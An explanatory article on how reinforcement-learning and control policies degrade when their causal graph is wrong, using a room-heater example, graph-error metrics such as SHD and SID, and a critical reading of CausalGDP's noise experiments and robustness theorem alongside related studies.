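# How learned control policies behave when their causal model is wrong

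## What does it mean for a control policy to use a wrong causal model?

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a policy is the rule an agent or controller uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A thermostat's policy can be as simple as switching the heater on when the reading drops below 19 degrees. Reinforcement learning finds more complicated policies by trial and error, using the rewards that follow each action. Some methods also supply the policy with a causal model, usually a graph whose arrows show which variables in the system affect which. An accurate graph lets a policy ignore variables that are only correlated with the outcome and rely on those that change it. But engineers seldom know the whole graph, so they mostly estimate it from data, and the estimate often has some arrows wrong.

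*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2024) distinguishes the environment's full set of causal mechanisms from the agent's diagram, which is a sparser summary of them. It notes that the literature mostly assumes the two match. A causal model is wrong when the diagram does not match the mechanisms. Data alone cannot always reveal the mismatch. The paper's 2026 version shows that several decision problems can fit the same observations and still call for different decisions.

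### A heater, a room and a thermometer

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

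Take a controller that heats a room. Once an hour it sets the heater power H, in kilowatts. The state consists of the room temperature R and the thermometer reading T. The reward is minus the gap, in degrees, between R and a target of 20. The return adds up the rewards and discounts the later ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a policy that leaves the room two degrees too cold forever has a return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The best possible return is 0, when the room stays at 20 degrees.

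The causal graph of this system is H → R → T, if one leaves out the influence of each variable on its own next value. Each arrow (edge) stands for a direct effect, and the variables with arrows into R are the parents of R. A structural causal model adds the quantities. In the definition that Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, use for their survey of methods that choose experiments with the help of a causal graph, each variable has an equation that computes it from its parents and from outside influences U. For the room, with invented numbers:

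R_next = 0.9 R + 2 H + U_R

T_next = R_next + U_T

U_R stands for the weather (a tenth of the outdoor temperature) and U_T for sensor noise. The graph records only which variables appear on the right-hand side, not the numbers 0.9 and 2, so a policy has to get those from somewhere else.

In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the intervention do(H = 1) replaces whatever normally sets the heater with the constant 1, cutting every arrow into H and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting a value is different from observing it. A thermometer reading of 25 degrees is good evidence that the room is warm, but forcing that reading by holding a match under the thermometer, which is do(T = 25), does not warm the room.

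A policy that learns from old records can mistake a correlation for an effect. Suppose that half of all days are cold (0 degrees outdoors) and half are mild (15 degrees), and that running the heater at half a kilowatt eventually warms the room to 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature. The previous occupant ran it on 90% of the cold days and 10% of the mild ones. The room then averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5 degrees on days with the heater on, and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 degrees on days with it off. A learner that treats this difference as the heater's effect will conclude that the heater cools the room by 2 degrees. The room would average 17.5 degrees if the heater ran every day and 7.5 if it never ran, so the true effect is a gain of 10 degrees.

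If the records omit the weather, it is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects two observed ones and makes them move together. In the notation of da Costa Cunha and colleagues, the observed average weights each value u of the confounder by P(u | s, a), its frequency in state s when someone chose action a. The interventional average uses P(u | s), its frequency in state s regardless of the action. The two weights are equal only when the confounder doesn't affect the choice of action.

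### Where the graph comes from and what the policy does with it

Causal discovery algorithms estimate the graph from data. The PC algorithm looks for independences. Heater power (H) and thermometer reading (T) move together, but they are independent among hours with the same room temperature (R), so PC leaves out an arrow between H and T. The same pattern would also fit T → R → H, or a room temperature that drives both of the others, so PC cannot determine the directions here without time order or an experiment. LiNGAM infers directions from noise that does not follow a bell curve, and NOTEARS turns the search into a numerical optimisation over edge strengths with a constraint against cycles.

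One of the assumptions behind causal discovery, faithfulness, rules out influences that cancel exactly, but control systems tend to produce such cancellations. A perfect thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees by adjusting the heater to offset changes in the weather. In its records, heater power varies and room temperature does not, so the two show no correlation. A discovery algorithm may therefore delete the arrow from heater power to room temperature, even though the thermostat relies on that effect to control the room.

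A policy can use the finished graph in at least five ways. The simplest is a mask, which removes the actions or inputs that the graph marks as irrelevant. The CausalPPO algorithm that da Costa Cunha and colleagues present ignores spurious input features by construction. If the graph lacks the arrow H → R, a mask on actions removes the heater from the policy's options, and later rewards cannot restore it.

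The graph can also influence the choice of action without fully determining it. *CausalGDP* (2026) uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Learned causal masks steer these steps towards actions that strongly influence future states and rewards, and the method keeps updating the masks while the policy runs.

A third use of a causal graph is to structure a dynamics model, a simulator used to train the policy. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) collects data with a random policy, estimates the graph with an algorithm such as PC under the constraint that causes precede effects, and trains neural networks to predict each variable only from its parents in the graph. Late in training, the policy learns only from simulated transitions, so a wrong arrow affects all the data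 it learns from.

The graph can also determine what the state contains. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, describes methods that shrink large problems by keeping only the parents of the reward and of the next state. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reviews related work that learns graphs over state variables to derive coarser states. If the graph is missing an edge, the reduced state can leave out a variable that the policy needs, and then it is no longer Markov.

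A graph also lets a policy share information between actions. If a radiator and a fan heater both affect comfort through room temperature, the policy can learn about one from a trial of the other. Causal Bayesian optimisation similarly uses passive records to make a first estimate for experiments that nobody has run yet. Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. If the graph is right but the records cannot determine an effect, a sound method starts from an uninformative estimate and is only slower as a result. If the graph is wrong, the starting estimate can be biased and overconfident. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) lists exploration and explaining decisions as further uses of a graph.

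### Kinds of error

A causal graph can omit a real effect (a missing edge), include one that does not exist (an extra edge) or point one the wrong way (a reversed edge). *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a method for choosing experiments on a system whose graph is assumed to be known, argues that these errors have different effects. ACE fits a small neural network for each variable, with the variable's parents in the graph as inputs. With enough experiments, the network can learn to give an extra parent a weight near zero. A missing parent leaves variation that the network cannot explain, whatever experiments follow. A reversed edge makes the network predict a cause from its own effect, which the paper considers the worst case. The argument concerns prediction error in individual mechanisms, not policy return, and the experiment meant to test it failed because it ran out of memory.

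Hidden confounders need their own category because the error is a variable missing from the graph. Huang and colleagues therefore test graph errors and omitted variables separately.

In the last kind of error, the model has all the right edges but the wrong strengths. Suppose it is 0 degrees outdoors, and in the controller's model the heater adds 4 degrees per kilowatt instead of the true 2. A controller that computes the power once and never changes it sets the heater to 0.5 kilowatts when 1 is needed, and the room settles at 10 degrees. A controller that measures the room every hour and recomputes the power needed to reach 20 in the next hour settles at about 18.2. The model is equally wrong in both cases, but feedback corrects most of the resulting temperature error in the second.

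A formula in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) puts strength errors and edge errors on one scale. The method there starts from a known graph of a linear system, estimates a matrix B of edge strengths and recommends the intervention

a = (I − B)μ*

where I is the identity matrix and μ* lists the averages one would like the variables to have. For variable i this means a_i = μ*_i − Σ_j B_ij μ*_j. An error of size δ in the strength of the arrow from j to i therefore shifts the recommended push on i by δ times the target for j. An arrow absent from the graph has its strength fixed at zero, so omitting it amounts to an error as large as its true strength. Leaving out a weak arrow can cost less than misjudging a strong one.

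### Counting wrong edges and counting wrong effects

Most papers report the quality of a learned graph as a structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges one must add, remove or reverse to turn it into the true graph. In the heater example, reversing R → T gives H → R ← T, which has an SHD of 1. A graph in which the thermometer depends directly on the heater instead of the room has H → T in place of R → T. Its SHD is 2, because correcting it takes one removal and one addition.

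SHD gives every edge the same weight, and it ignores what anyone wants to do with the graph. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed a measure closer to decisions. The SID is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which the effect of do(i) on j, computed with the learned graph, can come out wrong. The computation follows a fixed recipe. If the learned graph has j as a parent of i, the effect is zero. Otherwise one compares cases with different values of i but equal values of the parents of i, and averages over those parents:

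P(j | do(i)) = Σ P(j | i, parents of i) P(parents of i)

Three variables make six ordered pairs, few enough to check by hand.

| Learned graph | SHD | SID | Effects that come out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra edge H → T | 1 | 0 | none |
| Reversed edge, T → R | 1 | 3 | room on thermometer, thermometer on room, thermometer on heater |
| Missing edge H → R | 1 | 1 | room on heater |
| H → T in place of R → T | 2 | 1 | thermometer on room |

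In the reversed graph, the thermometer is a parent of the room, so the recipe predicts that warming the room leaves the reading unchanged. The thermometer has no parents in this graph, so the recipe holds nothing constant and treats the thermometer's correlations with the room and the heater as its effects on them. This graph has the worst SID of the four, although the graph with the misplaced thermometer has twice its SHD.

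Peters and Bühlmann give a five-variable example in which adding one edge gives a structural intervention distance (SID) of 0 and reversing one edge gives an SID of 8, although both errors have a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 1. They prove that in a system of p variables a single wrong edge can make up to 2(p − 1) inferred effects wrong, and that the SID is zero exactly when the learned graph contains every true edge, however many false ones it adds. The last result assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the learner still has to estimate from noisy data that the extra parents have no effect.

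The missing-edge row shows where SID stops being useful for control. The learned graph has no path from the heater to the room, yet SID counts the heater's effect on the room as correct, because the recipe takes the effect from the data and doesn't use the missing arrow. A policy that estimates effects this way would still heat the room, but one that uses the graph as a mask would discard the heater. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) comes closer to what a mask needs, because its algorithm first checks whether each graph has a directed path from i to j. If only one does, the algorithm computes a distance from the data, so the heater's effect on the room would enter the score. Neither version of the distance takes the reward into account, even though an error about the thermometer is harmless to a policy that never reads it.

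### Graceful and brittle

People use "graceful" and "brittle" loosely about policies. A neighbouring field has exact definitions. Learning-augmented algorithms are algorithms that receive a prediction, typically from a machine-learning model, with no guarantee that it is right. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, list three properties such an algorithm should have, and Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey, state them as bounds on the ratio between the algorithm's cost and the best possible cost:

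- Consistency: with a perfect prediction, the ratio is at most c.
- Smoothness: with a prediction error of η, the ratio is at most f(η), where f never decreases as the error grows.
- Robustness: for every prediction, however bad, the ratio is at most r.

None of these can replace the others. Zhao and colleagues point out that smoothness does not cap the damage if f grows without limit. Good values of c and r do not control what happens when errors are small.

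Benomar and Perchet give an example of that gap. A searcher on an infinite line must find a hidden target and has a prediction of its position. The algorithm walks out and back in alternating directions, doubling the distance each time, with the lengths chosen so that one trip turns round at the predicted spot. The walk is at most 3 times the direct distance if the prediction is right, and 9 times in the worst case. If the target lies slightly beyond the predicted spot, the searcher turns back just short of it and makes a full trip to the other side before reaching it. For a distant target, this raises the ratio from 3 to nearly 9. A target slightly closer than predicted does not cause this jump. They call an algorithm brittle when an arbitrarily small error is enough to reach the worst-case ratio. Aiming a random distance past the predicted spot removes the brittleness but raises the bound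 for a correct prediction from 3 to as much as 5.

Whether an algorithm can avoid brittleness and keep the best trade-off between consistency and robustness depends on the problem. Benomar and Perchet cite a proof that no algorithm can do both in one-way trading, where a seller converts a holding as prices come in. In the related problem of picking a single highest price, *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports algorithms that keep the best trade-off and whose performance declines gradually as predictions get worse.

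*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) applied two of these tests to control, for linear systems with quadratic costs. Its untrusted input was a stream of predictions, but the tests also apply to a causal graph. Let J(Ĝ) be the return of a policy that uses the learned graph Ĝ, J(G) its return with the true graph, and J₀ the return of the unguided baseline, which is the same policy trained without any graph. Consistency requires J(G) to be near the best achievable return and above J₀. Smoothness requires the loss J(G) − J(Ĝ) to be at most a function of the graph's error that starts at zero and rises steadily. Robustness requires J(Ĝ) to stay above a floor near J₀ for every Ĝ. A policy degrades gracefully if it passes the smoothness and robustness tests. A brittle failure is a large or unbounded loss from a small or plausible error.

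The transfer is not perfect. Edges are discrete, so the smallest possible error on the SHD scale is one whole edge. The shape of the curve also depends on the error measure. The same policy's performance may decline steadily as the number of wrong effects grows, but erratically as SHD grows. Finally, a policy often gathers the data used to build the next graph, so it partly causes the error in that graph. Zhao and colleagues call this feedback endogenous error and list it among the open problems of their field.

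Even with the same tests, the conclusion depends on the comparison. The following returns for two policies on a system with ten edges are invented.

| Graph | Return of policy A | Return of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right graph | 100 | 100 |
| 1 wrong edge | 92 | 72 |
| 2 wrong edges | 84 | 70 |
| 4 wrong edges | 68 | 70 |
| 6 wrong edges | 52 | 70 |
| Random graph | 35 | 70 |
| No graph | 70 | 70 |

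Compared with its performance under the correct graph, policy A degrades gradually, losing 8 points per wrong edge, while policy B loses 28 points at the first. However, policy B never does worse than it would with no graph, whereas policy A does worse from the fourth wrong edge on. With six wrong edges, policy A still scores 17 points higher than with a random graph, so its graph still carries causal information, even though the policy would do better without it. Policy A is the better choice for an engineer who expects one or two wrong edges, and policy B for one who expects six.

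A random graph with as many edges as the learned one is the comparison researchers can most easily forget. Any sparse graph reduces the number of inputs, which simplifies the learning problem and can raise the return even if the graph's arrows are wrong. If a learned graph does no better than a random one, its causal content did not produce the gain.

Comparing a policy with a graph-free method is useful even when the policy's graph is right. Huang and colleagues tested seven causal optimisation methods and one graph-free method on thirteen tasks, using the same starting experiments for every method. They gave the benchmark's own graph to the methods that need one, unless a method specified otherwise. No method was best on every task, and the graph-free one remained competitive on several. On those tasks, a policy would lose little by dropping the graph, so a small drop in score when the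 graph is wrong is not a reason to use it.

A causal graph can also leave individual edges unspecified. *Use What You Know* (2026) studied neural networks that are pretrained to estimate causal effects and accept a partial graph as an extra input. Their accuracy dropped quickly as the share of misdirected edges grew, but only gradually when the same kind of information was marked as unknown. These networks don't control anything, but the result suggests that comparing a doubtful graph with a copy whose doubtful edges are left blank is fairer than comparing it with no graph.

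The differences can also be small in one test environment and large in another. Caron and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system with the structure of the heater example, in which an indicator variable follows the state that earns the reward. In the training environment, the causal policy earned 19.06 per episode, against 18.64 for the same kind of simulator-based learner without a graph and 18.61 for a learner with no simulator. When they held the indicator at zero, like a broken thermometer, the causal policy still earned 19.05, while the other two fell to 16.96 and 17.64. The method had recovered the right structure, and the comparison included no damaged or random graph, so the experiment is evidence about consistency but not about smoothness or robustness.

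## What happens when noise is injected into the causal learning?

*CausalGDP* tests how a continuous-control policy copes with a wrong causal graph by deliberately damaging the graph and measuring the return again on three maze tasks. With the damaged graph, the return fell by 10 to 17%, which the paper describes as a slight degradation. The return also fell below the paper's figures for a similar policy with no causal graph.

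### How CausalGDP uses its graph

CausalGDP trains its diffusion policy by adding random noise to recorded actions and teaching a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy action. Each denoising step then removes some of the predicted noise.

The graph comes from NOTEARS, which the method runs on recorded states, actions and rewards. CausalGDP turns the result into four masks, which are arrays of numbers between 0 (negligible influence) and 1 (strong influence). They cover the effects of the state on the next state, of the action on the next state, of the next state on the reward, and of the action on the reward. Two networks, f and g, then learn to predict the next state s′ and the reward r from masked inputs:

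s′ = f(C_ss ⊙ s, C_as ⊙ a)

r = g(U_sr ⊙ s′, U_ar ⊙ a)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask value of 0 permanently removes an input. If a value is 0.5 where it should be 1, the network can compensate by doubling its weight on that input, so moderate errors in the masks may matter less than false zeros.

Both predictions are bell curves centred on the outputs of f and g. The model can therefore calculate how a small change in the action would alter the probability of a desired outcome. CausalGDP aims for a target reward taken from its offline data and adds the resulting gradient to every denoising step:

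ε_guided = ε − λ_k √(1 − ᾱ_k) ∇_a log p(s′, r | s, do(a))

Here ε is the noise the network predicts at step k, √(1 − ᾱ_k) is the noise level at that step, and λ_k is the guidance weight. With λ_k = 0, the formula gives an ordinary diffusion policy.

The heated room example shows how a wrong model affects this gradient. Suppose it is 0 degrees outdoors and 18 in the room, the target is 20, and denoising has reached a candidate heater power H of 1 kilowatt. If the model predicts a next temperature of 0.9 × 18 + bH with a variance of 1, the gradient with respect to H is b(20 − 16.2 − bH).

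| Heater effect b in the model | Gradient at H = 1 | Push on the heater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (true value) | +3.6 | up, as it should be |
| 4 (too strong) | −0.8 | slightly down |
| 0 (missing edge) | 0 | none |
| −2 (wrong sign) | −11.6 | strongly down |

If an edge is missing, the causal model gives no guidance and the rest of the policy controls the heater. If an edge has the wrong sign, which a learner can infer from confounded records, the guidance pushes the heater in the wrong direction, and this push is the largest of the four cases.

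CausalGDP keeps training the policy while it interacts with its environment. The policy learns to reproduce the guided noise prediction, which gradually builds the guidance into its weights, and to choose actions that a Q-network rates highly. The Q-network estimates an action's long-run return from the rewards the policy has received, without using the graph. It can therefore counteract wrong guidance, which plausibly explains why a bad graph does not ruin the policy.

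### Results on three mazes

The test uses the Maze2D navigation tasks from the D4RL benchmark in three sizes, umaze, medium and large. CausalGDP ran with a graph from NOTEARS, one from DirectLiNGAM (a version of LiNGAM), and one from a learning process disturbed by noise. The last column of the table gives the paper's figures for Diffusion-QL, a diffusion policy that relies on a Q-network and has no causal guidance. Returns are normalised, and higher is better.

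| Maze | NOTEARS | DirectLiNGAM | With noise | Diffusion-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 165.4 ± 6.2 | 163.1 ± 4.8 | 137.5 ± 5.0 | 159.3 |
| medium | 175.3 ± 4.3 | 177.0 ± 2.6 | 158.3 ± 6.5 | 174.2 |
| large | 266.2 ± 4.6 | 263.7 ± 4.0 | 228.3 ± 8.5 | 252.9 |

The noise lowered the score by 27.9 points (about 17%) on umaze, 17.0 (about 10%) on medium and 37.9 (about 14%) on large. These drops are several times the reported standard deviations. Switching between NOTEARS and DirectLiNGAM changed the score by at most 2.5 points. The paper describes this as robustness to the choice of discovery method, but the two methods may simply have found similar graphs.

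*CausalGDP* concludes that the policy stays stable and competitive with other baselines. The noisy variant does beat at least five of the eight competing methods on each maze, but most of those methods differ from CausalGDP in much more than the graph. Diffusion-QL is the closest to the same policy without a graph. It outscores the noisy variant by 21.8, 15.9 and 24.6 points on the three mazes, so by that comparison the wrong graph was worse than none.

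The gain from a good graph was also smaller than the loss from a noisy one. With the NOTEARS graph, CausalGDP beat Diffusion-QL by 6.1 points on umaze, 1.1 on medium and 13.3 on large. If a graph could only be as good as the NOTEARS graph or as bad as the noisy one, CausalGDP would score higher than Diffusion-QL on average only if the chance of the bad graph were below about 22% on umaze, 6% on medium and 35% on large.

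These calculations use figures from different experiments. *CausalGDP* took the best results for every baseline from the original publications instead of running the baselines, which favours the baselines. But CausalGDP also trains for 1,000 episodes of interaction on these tasks, whereas Diffusion-QL was designed to learn from a fixed dataset, and the extra experience should favour CausalGDP. Which bias is larger is unclear, so a gap of 16 to 25 points is suggestive but is not the result of a matched ablation. The 1.1-point advantage on medium is too small to rely on, and the paper's main results table gives CausalGDP 176.3 on that maze, one point more than the ablation table.

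Guidance from a causal graph can coincide with a lower score even when no noise is injected. In the same main table, CausalGDP beats Diffusion-QL on 15 of 21 tasks, ties on one and trails on five. Its largest deficit among the mazes is on the umaze version with dense rewards, where it scores 136.2 and Diffusion-QL scores 161.6. That 25.4-point gap is nearly as large as the loss from injected noise on the ordinary umaze.

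### How wrong was the noisy graph?

*CausalGDP* does not report how wrong the graph became. It states that the perturbations were added while the causal relationships were being learned and were meant to produce biased and inaccurate structures. The appendix lists learning rates, network sizes and one further setting for each task, but not the noise level, the number of random seeds or the structural Hamming distance. A 17% loss would suggest a fragile policy if one edge were wrong, but would be reassuring if the graph were almost random.

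It is also unclear how long the error lasted, because CausalGDP repeats causal discovery on new data during interaction. If the noise affected only the initial graph, later updates could have corrected much of the error, and the final scores would reflect a graph that was wrong only at the start. If the noise affected every update, the policy trained under changing errors throughout, some of which may have cancelled out.

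The accuracy of the undamaged graph is also unknown, because NOTEARS estimated it from data and the paper does not compare it with the true structure of the mazes. The experiment therefore compares a learned graph with a worse one, and does not show what return a correct graph would give. It tests only one level of damage, so it also cannot show whether the return falls steadily or drops at the first serious error. In the previous section's terms, the result counts against robustness, because the return fell below the nearest unguided baseline, but leaves smoothness untested.

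A matched test would need few changes to the existing setup. Setting λ_k to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged would give the unguided baseline. Setting every mask entry to 1 would keep the guidance but remove the causal selection of inputs. This would show whether the benefit comes from the graph or just from having a dynamics model. Random masks with the same number of zeros would test whether it matters which inputs the graph removes. Repeating the noise test at several measured graph distances would show how the results change with distance.

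The choice of tasks also limits the result. A point moving through a flat maze involves few variables, whereas *CausalGDP* presents its method as most useful for high-dimensional control. It reports no noise test on its simulated humanoid, robot-hand or kitchen tasks. A larger system has more possible edges to get wrong, but also more inputs that a good graph could usefully remove, so the maze results do not show whether the harm from wrong edges would outweigh the benefit of removing inputs.

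### What the theory guarantees

*CausalGDP* also argues mathematically that inaccurate guidance cannot cause a catastrophic collapse. The argument starts from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For an unguided policy π and a guided policy π_g,

J(π_g) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

E averages over the states the guided policy visits and the actions it takes there, with later steps discounted. The advantage A(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the unguided policy, minus the return from following the unguided policy from s onward. If γ = 0.9 and the guided policy's actions have an average advantage of −0.5, its return is 5 lower than the unguided policy's.

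The paper then bounds this difference by how far apart the two policies are. It measures their distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they separate. Slightly simplified, with A_max as the largest possible size of an advantage, the proof arrives at

|J(π_g) − J(π)| ≤ 2 A_max √(KL/2) / (1 − γ)

The theorem as stated lacks the factor 2, which changes the constant but not the shape of the bound.

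To connect the KL divergence to the guidance, the proof treats denoising as a continuous process and obtains

KL = E ∫ ‖u_t / g(t)‖² dt

where u_t is the total guidance at denoising time t and g(t) is the size of the random noise in the process. The paper states that the KL divergence grows linearly with the guidance, so that its square root, and with it the loss, grows more slowly than the guidance. But the formula contains the square of the guidance. Doubling u_t quadruples the integral, apart from changes in the actions over which it averages, and the square root then doubles. The bound is therefore linear in the size of the guidance, not sub-linear.

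With γ = 0.99 and advantages between −1 and 1, if the guidance gives a KL divergence of 0.02, the bound on the change in return is 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20. Doubling the guidance strength raises the KL divergence to 0.08 and the bound to 40, whereas the paper's reading would give about 28. At five times the original strength, the bound reaches 100. The theorem adds no protection at or above this strength, because the lemma alone gives a limit of 100: an average advantage cannot exceed 1 in size, and 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

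A linear bound could still be useful, since it means that weak guidance keeps the policy near its unguided performance. But the bound contains no measure of the graph's accuracy. It is the same for right and wrong graphs whose guidance is equally strong, so it limits the gain from a good graph as much as the loss from a bad one. The theorem also does not limit how strong a wrong graph's guidance can be. In the heater example, the wrong sign produced the strongest guidance, and a variance of 0.1 instead of 1 would make it ten times stronger. The guarantee for a wrong model therefore gets weaker as the model becomes more confident.

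The theorem also compares sampling from one policy with and without the added guidance. In CausalGDP, training builds the guidance into the policy's weights, so removing the added term afterwards does not restore the policy that training without a graph would have produced. That policy is the baseline that matters to an engineer, and the distance to it can be larger than the theorem's KL divergence suggests. The paper reports no KL divergence for the noisy variant, so readers cannot compare the measured losses with the bound.

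Another proposition in *CausalGDP* deals with stability, but of the sampler. A computer carries out the continuous denoising process in small steps of length Δt, and steps that are too large can make the numerical error grow. The proposition requires

Δt ≤ δ / (L_f + g(t)² L_s + |γ_t| L_φ + |β_t| L_ω)

The L terms measure how abruptly each part of the process changes when the action changes slightly, γ_t and β_t are the weights of the state and reward guidance, and δ is between 0 and 1. If guidance raises the denominator from 50 to 100, the sampler must take steps half as long.

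This concerns the computation of a single action. A sampler can meet the condition every hour and accurately compute full heater power each time, while the room keeps getting hotter. Closed-loop stability, which concerns how the room behaves under repeated decisions, requires a separate argument.

The paper also claims that its guidance estimates the gradient of a causal value function, so following it leads towards higher reward. It defines this value as the expected immediate reward after do(a) and computes it with the learned model. If the model wrongly treats the heater as a cooler, the guidance leads towards actions that only the wrong model predicts will increase reward. The claim also covers only the next reward, so the method has to rely on the Q-network to favour actions that slightly lower the immediate reward but greatly increase later rewards.

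### Other experiments with damaged graphs

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, damaged the masks of a world model, a network that predicts an environment's next state. In these environments, several agents must coordinate, for example by passing each other in a narrow corridor. Discovery software estimates a causal graph from demonstrations, and a soft mask weights each of the network's inputs by the statistical significance of its causal links.

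Corrupting the mask raised the prediction error in all six groups of environments, by a median factor of 1.16 to 17.9. A corrupted mask was also worse than no mask. The error rose most when the demonstrations contained the most random actions. A network could learn the dynamics well from such data without a graph, so it may have had more accuracy to lose from a wrong mask.

Ghosh also found that a good mask often added little. Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs correlated with better predictions, but the correlation disappeared after controlling for the amount of random action in the data. Given the same data, a model without a graph generally matched the masked one. The mask helped when information was missing. In a stretched version of one environment, where agents saw only part of the state, the masked model had 0.53 times the error of the model without a graph. As in the mazes,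 a wrong graph could hurt performance more than a good one helped, although Ghosh measured prediction error and not policy return.

*Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that learns from images of objects that can push one another. At each moment, the model selects which objects to connect by causal edges. One test replaced this selection with random edges and kept the rest of the training unchanged. With three objects and two random seeds, the share of correct predictions one step ahead fell by at most 0.27 percentage points, so a short prediction test could easily have missed the damage. Ten steps ahead, the share fell by 8.45 points, because errors accumulate as each prediction feeds into the next. An agent that planned with the model also collected less reward.

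Random edges may do only mild damage in this setting because three objects form only three pairs, so a random choice often finds the right one. Orujlu and colleagues note that the damage could be greater with more objects. An incomplete graph can still be useful. Even without random edges, their graph recovered only about 40% of the true interactions, yet the full model broadly outperformed densely connected ones in prediction and planning.

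Corrupting the causal graph does not always lower the score. When Huang and colleagues tested causal Bayesian optimisation with corrupted graphs, some runs scored higher than the corresponding runs with the correct graph. They treat this as a sign that the method is sensitive to the graph, not that errors are beneficial.

The most informative experiment on how performance declines as noise increases uses a graph that is not causal. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PATH, which uses a graph to decide which training environment should follow which. The experiment replaced a set share of these transitions with jumps to random environments and averaged the results over five seeds. It used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot with continuous controls.

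| Training method | MiniGrid, share solved | BipedalWalker, return |
|---|---|---|
| PATH, no random jumps | 0.76 | 198.1 |
| PATH, 10% random jumps | 0.67 | 184.6 |
| PATH, 30% random jumps | 0.53 | 168.2 |
| PATH, 50% random jumps | 0.43 | 139.1 |
| ACCEL, the strongest competing method | 0.56 | 142.3 |

Performance falls roughly in proportion to the noise. In the table, PATH still beats ACCEL on BipedalWalker with 30% random jumps, but the two are about level at 50%, where the graph is no longer worth using. On MiniGrid, PATH has already lost its lead at 30%. The paper emphasizes that PATH at 50% still beats two weaker methods, which is true but leaves out the comparison with ACCEL.

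A wrong causal graph may not produce the same smooth curve. PATH draws a new random jump each time, so one bad transition has little lasting effect. A reversed edge in a causal graph introduces the same error at every decision, and a policy can adapt its whole behaviour to that error. To reproduce this, an experiment has to introduce the error into the graph once and keep it fixed during training.

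Errors that arise in a causal model without being injected are weaker evidence of how such errors affect a policy, because a poor return can have other causes. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* compares its method with a rival that uses an explicit causal model, and attributes the rival's weaker results partly to unstable causal discovery. However, the comparison did not vary the quality of the causal graph.

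In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested whether more accurate causal graphs go with better control. They trained a controller ten times on CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole. The learned graphs averaged 6.8 edges, compared with 5 in the true graph, and contained about 70% of the true edges. Graph accuracy had no detectable relation to the controller's gain in return over a version without the causal planner (correlation −0.15, p = 0.67). This does not show that graph errors are harmless, because the graph had no direct way to affect the return. A safeguard stopped the planner from ever changing the policy's preferred action, and the evaluation always used that action. Zhang and colleagues attribute any difference on CartPole to another component.

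In development runs on a second task, Pendulum, letting the planner act lowered the scores. The controller must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Without the planner, it scored −1278.3 in the training environment and −1234.7 with a heavier and longer pendulum. With a strong planner, the scores fell to −1332.3 and −1268.5, losses of 54 and 34 points. The learned model may not be the only cause. Swinging up a pendulum takes a carefully timed sequence of pushes, but the planner could choose among only three simple action patterns, so it might have lowered the scores even with a perfect causal graph.

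## Why do some model errors cost a little and others destabilise the system?

The maze experiments with CausalGDP did not show how the loss grows as the model gets worse. For any system with bounded rewards, the simulation lemma limits the loss, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. Sharper results for linear systems show that one error can cause almost no loss while another of the same size makes the system diverge.

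### What the simulation lemma guarantees

The lemma compares what a policy earns in the real system with what the model predicts it will earn. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let V(s) be the policy's expected return from state s and V̂(s) the model's prediction, with every reward between 0 and 1. The largest error in a predicted reward is ε_R. The largest error in the next-state probabilities, added up over all next states, is ε_T. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states has ε_T = 0.02, because 1% is missing in one place and 1% is surplus in another. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as

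|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. With γ = 0.99 it is 100. The effect of transition errors can grow with the square of the horizon because an error can occur at any of about 100 steps, and each one can distort the predicted rewards of the 100 steps after it. A reward error affects only its own step. According to the survey, this quadratic growth is why some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time.

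Suppose γ = 0.99 and the model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 5% of the probability on the wrong next states at each step. The lemma then bounds the value error by 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0002 = 495. Returns in this setting lie between 0 and 100, so the error can't exceed 100 anyway and the bound is uninformative.

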